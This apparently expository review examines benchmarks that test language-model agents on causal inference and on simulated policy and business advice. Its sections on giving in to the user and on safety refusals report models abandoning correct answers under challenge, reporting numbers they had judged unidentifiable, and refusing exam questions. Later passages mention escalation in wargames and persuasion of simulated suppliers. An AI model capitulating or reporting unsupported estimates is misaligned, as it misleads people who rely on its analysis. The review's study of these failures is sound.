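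Leban and colleagues had twelve agents take each of two exams three times. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in proportions based largely on published causal studies, and 16 of them have answers that are not identifiable. The hard exam has 200 tasks, 56 of them with answers that are not identifiable, and most of its tasks use very noisy measurements. The table shows eight of the agents.

| Agent | Pass rate, realistic | Pass rate, hard | Overall score, realistic | Overall score, hard |
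|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% | 0.35 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% | 0.66 | 1.59 |

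All the agents found it easy to work out the graph, giving a perfect answer in 606 of 612 attempts on the 17 tasks that asked for it. They only had to read the graph's arrows from a story written to express them, which is much easier than inferring a graph from data.

The agents had far more trouble deciding what the graph allowed them to conclude. In 59% of their wrong answers to discrete questions, they claimed that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because the scene contained an instrument. In another 19%, they abstained even though the effect was identifiable. Many of these abstentions came from "front-door" graphs, in which a hidden confounder affects both treatment and outcome, but the treatment affects the outcome only through a measured variable.

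For example, suppose that a drug improves recovery only by lowering blood pressure, and that the hidden confounder does not affect blood pressure directly. An analyst can then estimate the drug's effect on recovery by combining its effect on blood pressure with the effect of blood pressure on recovery. Agents often noticed the hidden confounder and abstained. In one such scene, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.5 abstained in all three attempts, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 gave a number each time.

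The next table shows how often agents made each kind of mistake, as a share of the tasks where they abstained or should have abstained.

| Agent | Should have abstained, realistic | Should have answered, realistic | Should have abstained, hard | Should have answered, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48% | 4% | 9% | 8% |
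| GLM 5.3 | 54% | 0% | 22% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 0% | 31% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 6% | 11% | 17% |

The only discrete questions Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong on the realistic exam were unanswerable ones, so a test without them would have made it look perfect. The percentages for that exam come from only about 16 tasks per run, but the hard exam confirms that GPT-6 Astra is unusually good at knowing when to abstain.

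### Intervals that miss the truth

GPT-6 Astra has the best pass rate on both exams but comes fourth on the hard exam's overall score. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, comes first. The main reason is the difference in quality between their 95% intervals.

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Suppose an agent analyses 20 hospitals and gives a 95% interval for the effect of treatment in each. About 19 of the intervals should contain the true effect. If only eight do, the coverage is 40%, and anyone who relies on the intervals will be far too confident. Leban and colleagues found that, across both exams, the agents' intervals for causal effects contained the true value 39% of the time. Coverage was 79% when the data had no measurement noise and 29% with the most noise.

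They report that 72% of the intervals that missed the true effect were centred near it but too narrow. That share is too generous, because their measure of relative error evidently divides by one plus the size of the effect. In one scene, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". The estimate missed 86% of the effect, but the error is only 9% by their measure, which counts as acceptable. All eight leading models made an error of this size in every attempt at that scene. A minister who read any of these analyses might well conclude that the policy had no effect.

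Noisy readings had weakened the relationships in that scene's data. Most agents calculated standard intervals, which account for random variation in the sample but not for bias left after an imperfect correction for noise. This may be why coverage fell so sharply in the noisiest scenes.

The overall score penalises such misses heavily. An interval's basic penalty is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true effect. If the true effect is 0.10, an interval from 0 to 0.30 has a penalty of 0.30, while one from 0.12 to 0.14 has a penalty of 0.02 + 40 × 0.02 = 0.82. *CausalDS* then divides this penalty by one plus the size of the effect and caps the result at 10.

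The penalty for a wrongful abstention is only 1, so for an effect of 0.10, an agent that misses by three percentage points does worse than one that refuses to answer. GPT-6 Astra gave a valid number for all 93 questions on the hard exam that required one, and GLM 5.3 did so for about 83, so some of GLM 5.3's lead may come from questions it did not answer. When agents are instead compared by their average rank across the parts of the score, Claude Fable 5.1 comes first, GPT-6 Astra second, and GLM 5.3 ties for third.

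An agent's estimates may also vary widely between attempts. In a scene with a true effect of 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82. Everyone in the lower half of the confounder's range had received the treatment, and nobody in the top tenth had, so there were few comparable cases. The result depended on which formula the agent used to fill the gap. *CausalDS* would mark an abstention here as wrong, because the graph makes the effect identifiable given unlimited data. A careful statistician might still decline to give a number, or give a very wide interval.

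### Refusals for safety reasons

Anthropic's safety system blocked some requests to Claude Fable 5.1, so it sometimes gave no answer for reasons unrelated to causal inference. On the realistic exam, it correctly answered 82.5% of the discrete questions that did not call for abstention, while the other eleven agents correctly answered between 88% and 100%. Blocked numerical questions lowered its score less, because the scoring leaves out numbers that an agent fails to supply.

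For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues first showed 686 candidate scenes to Claude Fable 5.1 and removed the 67 that triggered a refusal. The model's overall score ranked second on the hard exam and fifth on the realistic one. The hard exam is the better guide to its causal reasoning. But a user who asks about a blocked topic will get no analysis, and only the realistic exam's score reflects those refusals.

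### When the answer key is another analyst's estimate

Invented scenes do not show whether agents can handle the data that researchers use. Two recent tests therefore take questions from published studies. Nobody knows the true effects in most of these studies, so the tests compare an agent's analysis with one by human researchers.

In *CauSciBench*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues assembled more than 300 questions from research papers, textbook examples and simulated studies. One question, from a 1993 paper by the economist David Card, asks how education affects earnings. Card used living near a college as an instrumental variable. The reference answer is that a year of education raises the logarithm of wages by 0.132 (standard error 0.049), which means wages rise by about 14%.

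*CauSciBench* counts an estimate as accurate if it is within 5% of the reference, here between 0.125 and 0.139. The reference's standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.228, which is more than 14 times as wide. An agent that makes a different but defensible choice could get an estimate well inside that interval and still be counted as inaccurate.

Agents chose the reference method less often on published studies than on textbook or simulated ones. Averaged over four prompting styles, GPT-5-mini scored 54 out of 100 for its choice of method on published studies and 82 on each of the other two types. OpenAI's o3 scored 65 on the published studies but picked the right control variables only 52% of the time. Models often defaulted to ordinary regression. Acharya and colleagues attribute the lower scores to messier data and more complicated designs. The scores may also be lower because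 published studies more often allow several reasonable methods, while the answer key accepts only one.

The other test, *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), requires more detail about the method. It has 174 questions about 139 datasets from 73 research papers and three textbooks. An agent has to name its general strategy and specify the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and any details the strategy requires, such as a cutoff. It also has to estimate the effect. GPT-5.3 named the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got the full specification right for only 38%.

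| Strategy | What the analyst compares | Strategy right | Everything right | Median error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cutoff | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrumental variable | Cases for which an instrument shifted the treatment differently | 86% | 36% | 50% |
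| Adjustment for covariates | Treated and untreated cases with similar backgrounds | 40% | 30% | 4% |

Some of the failures come from terminology. On 28 of the 44 discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the quantity a "local average treatment effect", where the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". Economists often use GPT-5.3's term for the effect at a cutoff. If these answers contained no other mistakes, accepting them would raise the share of fully correct specifications from 38% to 54%.

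Another 24 failures involved the IHDP data on premature infants. GPT-5.3 treated the data as if they came from a randomised trial, although the answer key requires adjustment for 25 covariates. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused this error. GPT-5.3 may also have recalled from training that the data originally came from a randomised trial.

GPT-5.3's most common mistake, in 42 cases, was to leave out necessary control variables. For example, on two questions about how quotas for women in parliament affect spending on public health, it adjusted for nothing, while the reference analysis adjusts for countries' earlier trade, foreign aid and other characteristics.

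Even so, 83% of GPT-5.3's estimates fell within the reference analysis's 95% interval, and only two of the 174 were significant in the opposite direction. An incomplete specification can therefore still produce a similar estimate. But the reference estimate could itself be biased, so this agreement doesn't show that the details rarely matter. In LaLonde's job-training data, several methods agreed with one another but missed the experimental result. An agent that improved on the published analysis would lose marks. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that more than one strategy may be defensible. All their questions from research papers come from political science.

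### Giving in to the user

Some tests measure only whether a model can spot bad evidence. According to Leban and colleagues, *CausalPitfalls* covers classic statistical traps such as Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment looks harmful overall but helps within every group, as in the hospital's records. However, a model that can spot a trap may still back down when a user disagrees.

*CausalT5K* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases, many of which present a causal claim with its evidence. Some claims are sound, such as one based on a lottery, and others are flawed. In one flawed case, a company advertises a mutual fund that has beaten the market for ten years, but the company launched 20 funds and now markets only this one. When the evidence is insufficient, a model should identify the problem, ask for the missing information and decline to endorse the claim.

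The published results come from smaller pilot sets and older models. The first two columns below cover 100 cases. The last two cover 304 other cases, before and after a challenge such as "I suspect you are wrong, rethink".

| Model | Sound claims accepted | Flawed claims rejected | Right at first | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 87.8% | 84.5% |
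| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 61.8% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% | 81.6% | 20.7% |

Even GPT-3.5 rejected every flawed claim, so the flaws in the first set cannot have been hard to find. The models differed mainly in how many sound claims they also rejected.

How much this matters depends on what share of a user's claims are sound. Suppose a ministry asks Claude Haiku 3.5 about 100 claims, 80 of them sound. At the rates in the table, it would wrongly reject 48 sound claims and accept about one flawed claim. It would be right 51 times, while a model that accepted every claim would be right 80 times. If only 20 of the claims were sound, Claude Haiku 3.5 would be right 85 times and the model that accepted every claim 20 times. Geng and colleagues report the rates for sound and flawed claims separately because a single accuracy figure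 doesn't show this difference.

When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned three-quarters of its correct answers. Geng and colleagues' figures hardly support their conclusion that more capable models give in more easily. GPT-5.2 abandoned the smallest share of its correct answers, 13%, and Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, abandoned the largest, 76%. GPT-3.5 improved after the challenge because it corrected all its wrong answers and abandoned only a fifth of its correct ones.

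Models can also fail to act on a problem they have noticed. In another pilot with 1,000 cases, five models detected between 77% and 91% of the flaws, but their final answers still contained about half of those they had detected. Similarly, in a *CausalDS* scene with an instrument, Claude Opus 4.8 noted that the effect was not identifiable without further assumptions, then added an assumption and reported a number.

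### Asking for advice

A user can discourage caution without disputing anything, just by asking what to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) uses six scenarios about companies that adopt AI, each with a correlation that does not establish a cause. In one, labour costs are 15% lower at firms that use AI, but these firms may also differ in size and industry. Each scenario has an academic version, which asks for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", and an advisory version, which asks for help with a management decision.

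Four models answered each version ten times, which gave 480 replies. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each reply from 0 to 3. A reply counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required it to identify a specific problem such as confounding or reverse causation. After the advisory replies in a second round, Okumura asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Model | Cautious, academic | Cautious, advisory | Cautious after reconsidering |
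|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all the cautious advisory replies came from one scenario, in which a company asks "How should we judge this?" In the other five, the user asks for a recommendation or for help presenting one, and only one of 200 replies was cautious. A single sentence was enough to make the models mention the problems, so they could clearly identify them.

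Okumura suggests that helpfulness suppresses the models' caution. The experiment cannot establish this, because the academic prompt and the request to reconsider both mention causal relationships and the advisory prompt does not. The models may discuss causal problems only when someone asks about them. An advisory prompt that also mentioned causal relationships would help separate the two explanations. Under either one, a manager who does not know to ask about causal problems is less likely to be warned about them.

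The grading has weaknesses too. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models tested, although Okumura checked 50 of its advisory answers by hand and agreed with the judge's score on 90% of them. The grades measure whether a reply mentions causal problems, not whether the model changed its recommendation after reconsidering. Because none of the six scenarios contained good evidence, a model that warned about confounding in every reply would have scored 100%. Scenarios with a proper randomised trial would have exposed such a model, as the sound claims in *CausalT5K* did with Claude Haiku 3.5.

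## Simulated epidemics, economies and rivals as tests of advice

Okumura's grades measured whether a reply warned about confounding, not whether a manager who followed the advice would have done well. To grade the recommendation, a tester has to know how every option would have turned out, so the tester runs each candidate policy in a simulator. The tester asks the adviser to choose a policy and scores the choice by its regret, the gap between its outcome and the best available outcome.

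### Accurate forecasts and good choices

Suppose a simulated epidemic kills 120 people under policy A, 100 under policy B and 180 under policy C. Two advisers forecast the deaths under each policy, and each recommends the policy for which it forecasts the fewest.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Recommendation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True deaths | 120 | 100 | 180 | | |
| First adviser's forecast | 105 | 106 | 178 | A | 20 |
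| Second adviser's forecast | 200 | 150 | 300 | B | 0 |

The first adviser's forecasts miss by about 8 deaths on average and the second's by about 83, but only the second recommends the best policy. It exaggerates every figure but still ranks the policies correctly. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) similarly warn, in slides on epidemic modelling, that accurate forecasts are not necessarily useful for policy.

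The size of the forecasts matters again once policies have costs. Suppose B is so expensive that the government would prefer it only if it saved over 30 more lives than A. It saves 20 more, so A is now the best policy. The first adviser still recommends A and has no regret. The second recommends B because it expects B to save 50 more, so its regret is equivalent to 10 deaths. Two testers who weigh costs differently can therefore rank the same advisers in opposite orders.

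To calculate regret, the tester also has to know which policy is best, which is easy with three options but soon becomes impractical as the number grows. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, a review of programs that learn policies by trial and error, describes a study of school closures during a simulated influenza epidemic in Britain. In one version, the program could close a district's schools for six of 43 weeks. A computer could try all of the roughly 6.1 million ways to choose those weeks, and the program's choices came close to the best. For 11 connected districts, the researchers instead compared a joint policy with policies learned separately for each district. Most tests of language models likewise compare advisers with one another, with a simple rule or with history, so they can show which adviser did better but not how far it fell short of the best policy.

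### Advice from models that disagree

During an epidemic, governments consult models that are much simpler than the epidemic and whose predictions often differ. Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026) reproduce this situation in *Simulate, Reason, Decide* to test MechSim, their system for reasoning about simulators. A detailed "oracle" simulator stands in for reality and ranks six to nine candidate policies. The language model receives only the predictions of four to six simpler simulators. For example, the measles oracle simulates individual people, while the simpler simulators track only the numbers who are susceptible, infected, vaccinated and so on.

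A simulator might predict that closing schools will reduce the peak of an epidemic, but its users may not know whether that prediction comes from less transmission between children or from an arbitrary assumption about who meets whom. MechSim has a language model list each simulator's assumptions and trace how they lead to the predicted outcome. It then changes an assumption and reruns the simulator to see whether the prediction depends on it. It also looks up relevant research and checks that the recommendation follows from the evidence.

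Yang and colleagues compared MechSim with three other ways of organising a language model's reasoning, all using the same simulator outputs. The table shows the share of top-three recommendations that were among the policies the oracle preferred, first for MechSim and then for the best of the other three methods.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 82% / 71% | 83% / 67% | 83% / 80% |
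| Supply chains | 90% / 82% | 97% / 91% | 91% / 87% |
| Measles | 61% / 72% | 72% / 69% | 78% / 72% |

MechSim did best in eight of the nine comparisons. It cannot have succeeded by exploiting quirks in the oracle simulator, because the oracle scores the advice but does not guide it.

However, these scores are less impressive than they look, because a random choice would also score well. For COVID-19 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the published figures imply that the oracle's preferred set contained about five policies. A random choice would then score 56% with nine candidates and 83% with six. A simple baseline, such as ranking the policies by their average result across the simulators, would help show how much MechSim's reasoning adds.

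The measure also ignores order within the top three. In the earlier example, if A and B both counted as preferred, both advisers would score 100% on their top two, although one recommended a policy under which 20 more people died. Yang and colleagues report a quantity called regret for a separate task, in which the model chooses a simulator for forecasting. Regret is how much less accurate the chosen simulator is than the best one, so it does not measure the harm a bad policy choice would do.

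### Advice marked by the simulator that guided it

In several other studies, the adviser can try policies in the same simulator that later scores them. For *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) built a simulated American economy with households, firms, a bank and a government. Neural networks trained on survey data determine how much the households spend and work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model, had to set income taxes to maximise GDP. In one condition it chose a policy directly, and in the other it proposed several, tried them in the simulator and picked one.

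The model's tax policies led to a simulated GDP in 2025 that was 8.89% higher with the simulator's help than without it, and 10.29% higher when the simulation included a pandemic in 2020. When the model set pension rules instead, the corresponding gains were 2.05% and 2.69%. The model can evidently use a simulator to find policies that the simulator scores highly, but some improvement is to be expected when it can test its policies on the same simulator before submitting them.

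Whether those policies would raise real GDP depends on whether the simulated households behave like real ones. The model mostly chose lower taxes, and the households responded by working 13.29% more hours by 2025 in the version without a pandemic. Changes in working hours are among the simulator's worst predictions. On test data, its error for individual households was 0.94, on a scale where predicting the average change for everyone scores 1. These errors may partly cancel out across the population. But the surveys record how people's hours changed alongside their circumstances, which may differ from how they would change if the government cut taxes.

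The objective mattered as much as the simulator. When Mi and colleagues asked for the greatest social welfare instead of the highest GDP, the model chose higher taxes with the simulator than without it. Welfare in the final year was 34.40% higher, and GDP was 11.11% lower.

Mi and colleagues also compared their simulator with Mark Gertler's established 1999 economic model on the effects of early government borrowing. Both predicted more consumption and less investment in the short run. In Gertler's model, the stock of productive capital fell by 1.475% and output by 0.489%, while in the new simulator capital did not change and output rose by 0.098%. An adviser told to maximise output would therefore favour early borrowing in the new simulator and oppose it in Gertler's model. Nobody has observed the true effect, so the researchers say they cannot tell which model is right. Such disagreements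 are a good reason to score advice in more than one simulator.

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, simulated the 2020 COVID-19 epidemic in five and then 20 American states, with a separate language-model agent for each state. The agents could shift travel between weeks without changing the total. For example, if 80,000 people were due to arrive from another state over eight weeks, an agent could let in 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth. Across the states, infections were 39% lower and deaths 27% lower than under the policies that governments followed. The agents used the same kind of epidemic model that produced these results, so any error in how it links travel to infection affects both the advice and its score.

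### Checking the advice in a second simulator

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) took a step towards separating the two roles. Its language model proposes public-health measures, and a neural network trained on epidemic data predicts the consequences. After several simulated epidemics, the system stores lessons about what went wrong, such as acting too late, and uses them in later decisions. The table shows the neural network's predictions of how much each method would reduce hospitalisations over eight weeks compared with the historical policy.

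| Method | COVID-19, real US data | COVID-19, simulated data | Influenza, simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement-learning rival | 37.5% | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| Language model without lessons | 46.0% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Language model with lessons | 59.3% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

All the methods, including the rivals, relied on the neural network that scored them, so a method might do well by exploiting that network's mistakes. To check for this, Memon and colleagues reran the middle column's COVID-19 policies in the simulator that had generated the training data. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, and the reduction with lessons rose from 22.0% to 25.5%.

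This makes it unlikely that the language model was exploiting flaws in the neural network. But the network learned from the second simulator's output, so it probably shares that simulator's assumptions about how people respond to restrictions. If those assumptions are wrong, both will be wrong in the same way. Memon and colleagues could not do even this check for the real American data, where the claimed benefit is largest. The neural network estimates that the historical policy led to 406 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, so a 59.3% reduction would leave about 165, a figure that only the neural network supports.

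Memon and colleagues also compared six language models on the simulated COVID-19 data. Lessons reduced hospitalisations by an average of 16%, with reductions ranging from 1% for GPT-5 to 30% for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had the fewest hospitalisations with or without lessons, and GPT-5 had the most. This ranking is hard to interpret because the score counts only hospitalisations, so a model could have come first by imposing stricter measures, however much these disrupted schools and businesses. Separately, they compared the language model with a simple rule that tightened measures in proportion to the severity of the epidemic. At the same overall strictness, the rule achieved only 59% of the language model's reduction, so good timing and targeting account for some of the benefit.

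The lessons were useful only in similar epidemics. Lessons learned in California and New York reduced hospitalisations in other states by 9.0% during the same kind of wave. But lessons from the Omicron wave, when additional restrictions achieved little, made outcomes 12.1% worse in a simulated first wave. Few people were immune in the first wave, so stronger restrictions would have achieved much more, but the lessons led the system to restrict too little.

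### Six macroeconomic simulators and a deadline

Central banks often use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which calculate how an economy moves when households and firms plan ahead and random shocks disturb their plans. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to six macroeconomic simulators, most of them DSGE models. Each turn, the language model receives the state of the economy and a measure of how economic news has changed. It then picks an action, such as a change in interest rates, and the simulator moves forward one period.

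The planned experiments compare two reinforcement-learning methods with an untrained model, a simple rule, random actions and doing nothing. During training, the same simulator responds to the model's actions and scores them. Dubey and colleagues also plan to test the trained model on simulators left out of training, so that its evaluation does not rely only on the simulators that trained it. As of October 2026 they had not filled in the results, so the study does not yet show whether the training improves a language model's advice.

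They did report what happened when they chose the actions by hand. They scored each action with a loss that adds up squared deviations of inflation, output and similar variables from their targets, so lower is better. In a simulated recession, a small cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. When costs were pushing up prices, a hike raised it from 2,664 to 2,996. Of the five published actions, only a very small hike during stagflation reduced the loss, and only slightly.

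Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the short period over which they calculated the loss. Policies can take several quarters to work, while their downsides appear immediately, so an adviser trained on a short-term score may learn to do nothing. This explanation is plausible, but they have not shown that the same actions reduce the loss over a longer period, so the actions may simply be bad ones in these simulators.

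### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas pointed out a problem, now known as the Lucas critique, with using past data to predict the effects of a new policy. People act partly on what they expect, and a new policy can change their expectations, so a pattern that held for decades under the old policy may disappear.

Suppose households in a country without a state pension save 10% of their income. A model fitted to their records would predict that a family earning $50,000 will save $5,000 next year. If the government introduces a generous pension, the family may save only $2,000, because it no longer needs to save for old age. The model can't learn this from the records, however many families they cover, because none of those families expected a pension.

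Economists responded by building models, including DSGE models, that derive people's decisions from their goals, budgets and expectations. Such a model can recalculate the family's savings when the pension rules change, but the result will still be wrong if the model's assumptions about what the family wants or how far ahead it plans are wrong. The critique applies more strongly to the households in *Economic World Model*, because the networks that determine their behaviour stay fixed when the government changes its policy. These households can react to lower take-home pay, but apparently not to the announcement of a future tax rise.

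Epidemics raise the same difficulty because people become more careful when cases rise and relax when cases fall. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) tested a language model in two versions of a city of one million people. In the first, only government restrictions affected how fast the disease spread. In the second, people also took their own precautions.

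Leaving out immunity and random variation, an infected person in the simulator passes the disease to this many others:

2 × (1 − 0.8 × restrictions) × caution

Restrictions range from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully shut). Caution is always 1 in the first city. In the second, it equals 1 / (1 + 0.0005 × recent daily cases). The table shows the results with restrictions at 0.5.

| Recent daily cases | People ignore the disease | People adapt |
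|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

An epidemic grows when the reproduction number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In the second city, under the same restrictions, the epidemic shrinks at 1,000 cases a day but grows at 100. A mayor who saw cases fall and credited the restrictions alone would be surprised when cases rose again.

### A language model as mayor

The mayor in these simulations was GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Every week for most of a year, it received the latest case numbers and some memories of earlier weeks, forecast the next week's cases and set the level of restrictions. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested four versions of the mayor and ran each ten times in both cities. One used the model as it was, and another gave it a short text about how epidemics grow, how immunity slows them and how restrictions and public behaviour affect them. The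 other two averaged the decisions of ten copies of the model, with and without the text.

| Version | Total cases, people ignore the disease | Total cases, people adapt |
|---|---|---|
| One model with the text | About a third lower | About a third lower |
| Ten models without the text | About a third higher | Slightly higher |
| Ten models with the text | About half | About a third lower |

All the figures are relative to one model's results without the text. The model mostly reacted after cases had already risen, but acted earlier and more firmly when it was given the text.

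Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that averaging did harm because it made the mayor slower to change course. This fits the results better than their other explanation, that one copy's bad decision, such as removing all restrictions, could have a large effect on the average. That explanation seems weak because, if nine copies chose restrictions of 50% and one chose zero, the average would still be 45%.

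The mayor never ran the simulator, but the researchers wrote the text to match the feedback loops in each version of the city. They even told the mayor of the first city that people there ignored the disease unless the government imposed restrictions. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge that a real mayor would not have such reliable information.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers told the mayor to weigh health against the economy and to keep the city open by default, but measured only cases, forecast accuracy and the reduction in transmission. A mayor who ignored the instructions and shut the city all year would probably have had the fewest cases. Nobody calculated the best policy for the objective the mayor was given, so we cannot tell whether the text reduced regret or mainly made the mayor stricter.

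The second city also addresses the Lucas critique only partly. Its people respond to the number of cases, but always by the same formula. They cannot take a new restriction as a sign of danger and stay home before cases rise, nor can they lose trust in a mayor who keeps changing the rules.

### Rivals who respond

In business, a competitor may deliberately try to undo the effect of a decision. Suppose two firms sell equally attractive products, and customers find buying nothing just as attractive. Each option then gets a third of the customers. If one firm improves its product enough to double its weight in customers' choices, its share rises to 2/4, or 50%, and the other firm's falls to 25%. But if the other firm makes the same improvement, each gets 2/5, or 40%. An adviser who forecast 50% would then be wrong, despite understanding how customers choose, because the forecast left out the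 rival's response.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a choice formula of this kind in a market with eight firms, each run by a different language model for 500 simulated days. The models set prices, order stock, buy advertising and invest in research. They see their own records and public information, but not their rivals' plans. Fixed rules settle every sale, so the final profit or loss does not depend on anyone's judgement.

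Yan and colleagues then replaced one model at a time with a fixed rule, kept the other seven models and ran the market again with the same random seed. The other models could react differently to the rule. Comparing the two runs shows how the replaced model affected its own firm, its rivals and the market. The table gives averages over three seeds for five of the eight models, in thousands of dollars.

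| Model | Average profit or loss | Effect on own firm | Effect on seven rivals | Effect on whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +117 | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98 | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8 | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 |

The fixed rule lost $47,000 on average, less than five of the eight models did. GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than the rule would have in its place, but its rivals lost more than it gained. GPT-6 Astra left both its own firm and its rivals better off. A shareholder would be happy with either model, but a government that wanted a healthy industry would strongly prefer GPT-6 Astra.

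GPT-6 Astra had a fairly consistent effect on the market, which was positive with all three seeds. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect was negative with two seeds and positive with one. Effects on particular rivals were even less reliable, with only four of the 56 possible pairs of models showing an average effect larger than its variation between runs. Reusing a seed keeps the economic conditions the same, but the models' decisions still vary at random, so part of every difference is due to chance.

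Even with fixed rules, such a market has no single best strategy. Low prices may work well against seven cautious firms and badly against seven that match every cut. In *FM-Bench* (2026), a model manages a football club for 20 simulated years, and competitors respond to what it does, so a winning move becomes less effective with use. *CoffeeBench* (Yan et al., 2026) has each tested model run a coffee roaster against the same types of competitor. This makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking might change with different competitors.

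### Can a simple rule beat a language model?

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), language models ran a software start-up for 500 simulated days, beginning with $1 million and no customers. The models had to infer what customers wanted from sales records, complaints and social media. Competitors caught up faster when the company made general improvements than when it improved the product for a particular group of customers. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best runs with more than $1 million. No model did as well as a program that followed fixed rules.

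*FM-Bench* had the opposite result. All the language models kept their clubs going for 20 years, while the scripted managers failed in seven of nine runs. One difference is that Yan and colleagues chose the *CEO Arena* rule by testing candidates in 75 simulated markets, which in effect fitted it to the test, whereas the *FM-Bench* scripts did not respond to events. A model should therefore get little credit for beating a poor script, and less blame for losing to a script that its designers tuned on the same simulator.

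### When no rule determines the outcome

Explicit rules leave out much of what makes business difficult. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a conflict between realism and ease of evaluation, since real markets have hidden conditions and no single correct course of events. One way to add realism is to have a language model play the other side of a negotiation. Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench, an earlier test in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier can reward promises no real supplier would believe. A tested model could then earn more through persuasion than by running the business well. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year of running online shops, avoids this by having suppliers negotiate under fixed rules.

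Military and diplomatic crises are harder to reduce to rules because nobody has reliable equations for how a government will respond to a threat. In traditional wargames, human umpires often decide what happens next. Researchers now have language models play the governments, so whether a threat succeeds depends on how another model reacts.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight "nation agents" faced a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All the models escalated, and none calmed the crisis over the course of a simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced violence, but none made concessions or withdrew. *The Nuclear Decision-Making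 Benchmark* (2026) also evaluates models' tendencies, in scenarios ranging from escalation to arms control.

These results are a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, but they don't measure regret. Suppose a threat is worth +10 if the other side backs down and −50 if it escalates, while doing nothing is worth 0. Threatening is better only if the other side backs down more than five times in six. The threat is worth +4 on average if the other side backs down 90% of the time, and −32 if it does so 30% of the time.

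A tester could program the rival to back down at either rate and then calculate each adviser's regret exactly. The regret would show whether the adviser had worked out how the programmed rival behaves. It would be useful to a real government only if that government's opponent behaved the same way, and the tester would have no more evidence about that than the adviser does.

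## Predicting the results of real randomised trials

A score in a simulated city or market measures only how well an adviser understands that simulation. Randomised trials can test predictions about real people, one intervention at a time. Because chance decides who gets the treatment, a trial can estimate the average treatment effect even if nobody has identified the confounders. LaLonde used a trial's estimate to judge statistical methods, and researchers now use trials to judge language models.

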